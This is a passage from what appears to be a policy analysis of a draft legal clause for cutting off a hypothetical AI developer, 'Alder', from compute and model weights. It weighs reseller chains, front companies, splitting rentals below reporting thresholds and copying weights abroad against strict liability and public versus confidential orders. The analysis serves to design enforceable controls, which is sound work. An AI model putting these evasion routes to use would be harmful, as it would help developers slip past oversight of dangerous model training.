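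If the engineers leave without the weights, officials must give Birch notice and show that it is continuing Alder's training run. A genuinely new run would fall outside the clause, even though the engineers' experience might help them finish it sooner. The threshold of ten staff is arbitrary, and Alder could stay under it by sending nine engineers to each of several companies. It couldn't send nine a month to Birch, because everyone who has moved there since March 1 counts toward the ten.

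**Renting through two resellers.** A new front company, Fern, rents 500 H100s from Tern. Tern rents them from Sedge, and Sedge rents them from an operator in Texas. Over 30 days the rental comes to 360,000 H100-hours, so the operator must identify Sedge's large customers and Sedge must identify Tern's. The operator and Sedge can ask at the same time, so Sedge should have Fern's name within two working days. If Tern refuses to name Fern, Sedge can suspend the service.

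Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warn that operators' existing contracts may not entitle them to this information, so the clause overrides those contracts. But if Fern gives a false owner, everyone may accept its papers, and Alder can keep training until somebody connects the payments or log-ins to Alder.

Tern's own machines in Singapore are harder to restrict. If Tern has no US connection, officials may be able to act only through its chips. BIS has used chip controls this way to restrict remote access by companies from China and other restricted countries. It has also threatened import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion. Drafters cannot write that kind of pressure into a target clause because it depends on diplomacy.

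**Splitting work below a threshold.** Suppose Alder sets up five front companies, each of which rents 200 H100s from a different operator. Each company uses 144,000 H100-hours in 30 days, so its operator must report the rental but doesn't have to investigate the company's owners. Officials might then notice that one person is paying for all 1,000 chips. If Alder instead divided the work among 21 accounts with 48 chips each, it would have slightly more computing power and no account would be reported.

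Training across 21 unconnected sites would be very slow, though Alder could still run a finished model. Officials could lower the reporting threshold to five chips, but they would receive far more reports about students and start-ups and might miss Alder among them. If they already had evidence about some of the accounts, writing to those operators directly would be better.

### Automatic restrictions or named additions

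An automatic rule applies to a new company before officials know it exists, but it requires suppliers to investigate their customers. Mondaq's *New US Commerce Department Global License Requirements For Transactions Involving Affiliates* (2025) estimated that the Affiliates Rule had probably raised the number of restricted parties well into the tens of thousands. An order against Alder might cover a dozen companies, so the burden on suppliers is a much weaker objection to an automatic rule here.

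A better objection to applying the control limb automatically is that if Rowan's operator decides on its own that Rowan acts for Calder, Rowan loses its machines without an official finding it can challenge. Adding Rowan by name gives it a written decision to answer. But while officials wait for enough evidence to name Rowan, Pell can finish retraining the model.

The clause makes suppliers act on what they know and gives Rowan a ruling within five working days. If officials agree with the supplier, they should add Rowan to Annex A so that the next operator doesn't have to make the same judgement. BIS's rules for temporary denial orders favour speed even more, because a related person may not oppose the order's issue or renewal and can only appeal. That might be acceptable for Hazel, which Alder partly owns, but it would be harsh on Birch if all it had done was hire engineers.

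### Strict liability or knowledge

The clause makes a supplier strictly liable for two checks a clerk can carry out: searching Annex A and finding out who owns at least half of a direct customer. For everything else, officials must prove that the supplier knew or had reason to know. They might prefer strict liability throughout, because it is hard to prove what a salesman knew and because strict liability would give suppliers more reason to look for hidden customers.

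Fern shows why that would be unfair. Sedge can ask Tern about its customers, but it can't discover a nominee owner from convincing documents. If Sedge were liable anyway, its safest response would be to stop selling to foreign resellers, most of which have nothing to do with Alder. Under the clause, Sedge risks liability only if it doesn't ask or ignores a suspicious answer.

Even strict liability for share registers may be too severe when a customer has forged its register. Officials should waive the penalty for a supplier that checked the register and kept the record. They can also remove any doubt about a supplier's knowledge by writing to it. WilmerHale point out that BIS's remote-access rule includes a power to notify individual companies that they need a licence. If officials told Sedge that Fern was working for Alder, Sedge could no longer claim that it didn't know.

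### A public list or a confidential order

Every supplier, including operators that officials have never heard of, can search a public list. BIS publishes all its denial orders in the Federal Register and lists the people they cover on its website. Under the standard terms of a denial order, anyone who fails to comply with it violates the export rules, not just the person it names. It would be hard to justify penalising a small operator for breaking an order it had no means of finding. The clause's strict liability for dealing with a named customer therefore depends on publishing Annex A.

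A confidential letter can reach known suppliers before the target has time to react. If Alder learns on Friday evening that an order is coming on Monday, it can spend the weekend copying its weights to Ireland. Publicity may also attract thieves, since publicly labeling a model dangerous suggests its weights are worth stealing. Publicity can also damage a company that turns out to have done nothing wrong, especially if customers leave before officials correct the mistake.

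But secrecy doesn't last long once suppliers obey. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic became public the same night because Anthropic had to explain why its models had disappeared. Similarly, when Sedge turns off 500 chips, Alder will know something has happened and can start looking for another operator. From then on, keeping Alder's name off the public list mainly keeps the next operator from learning about the order, much as chip distributors may not have known about Megaspeed before BIS listed it.

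Officials could use both methods in sequence. They would first send confidential letters to Sedge, the Texas operator and any other known supplier, telling them to preserve the weights and cut off Alder at 9 am on May 3, and then publish the order at that time. If officials feared that Tern would warn Alder, they could ask Sedge to act first and tell Tern only when the order became public.

Longer secrecy would make sense if officials wanted to watch Alder's accounts and find out who else was helping it. They would then have to let the training run continue, or at least avoid cutting it off in a way that Alder noticed. Watching the accounts is probably a poor choice if officials think the model could become dangerous within days.

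Some information should stay confidential after publication. Suppliers need the names and company numbers in Annex A, enough of Annex B to recognise the model, and all the permissions in Annex C. They don't need instructions for bypassing the model's safeguards or the location of every copy of the weights. Officials should send account numbers only to the operators that issued them.

BIS's temporary denial orders show how to publish reasons without revealing everything. Each order must define the expected violation and explain why BIS acted without a hearing, while protecting national security, business confidentiality and the investigation. An order against Alder could likewise state that tests had found a serious danger without describing how to reproduce it. Officials would give Alder the unclassified evidence separately. If they later lifted the restriction on Hazel or Rowan, they would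 publish that decision wherever they had published the restriction.
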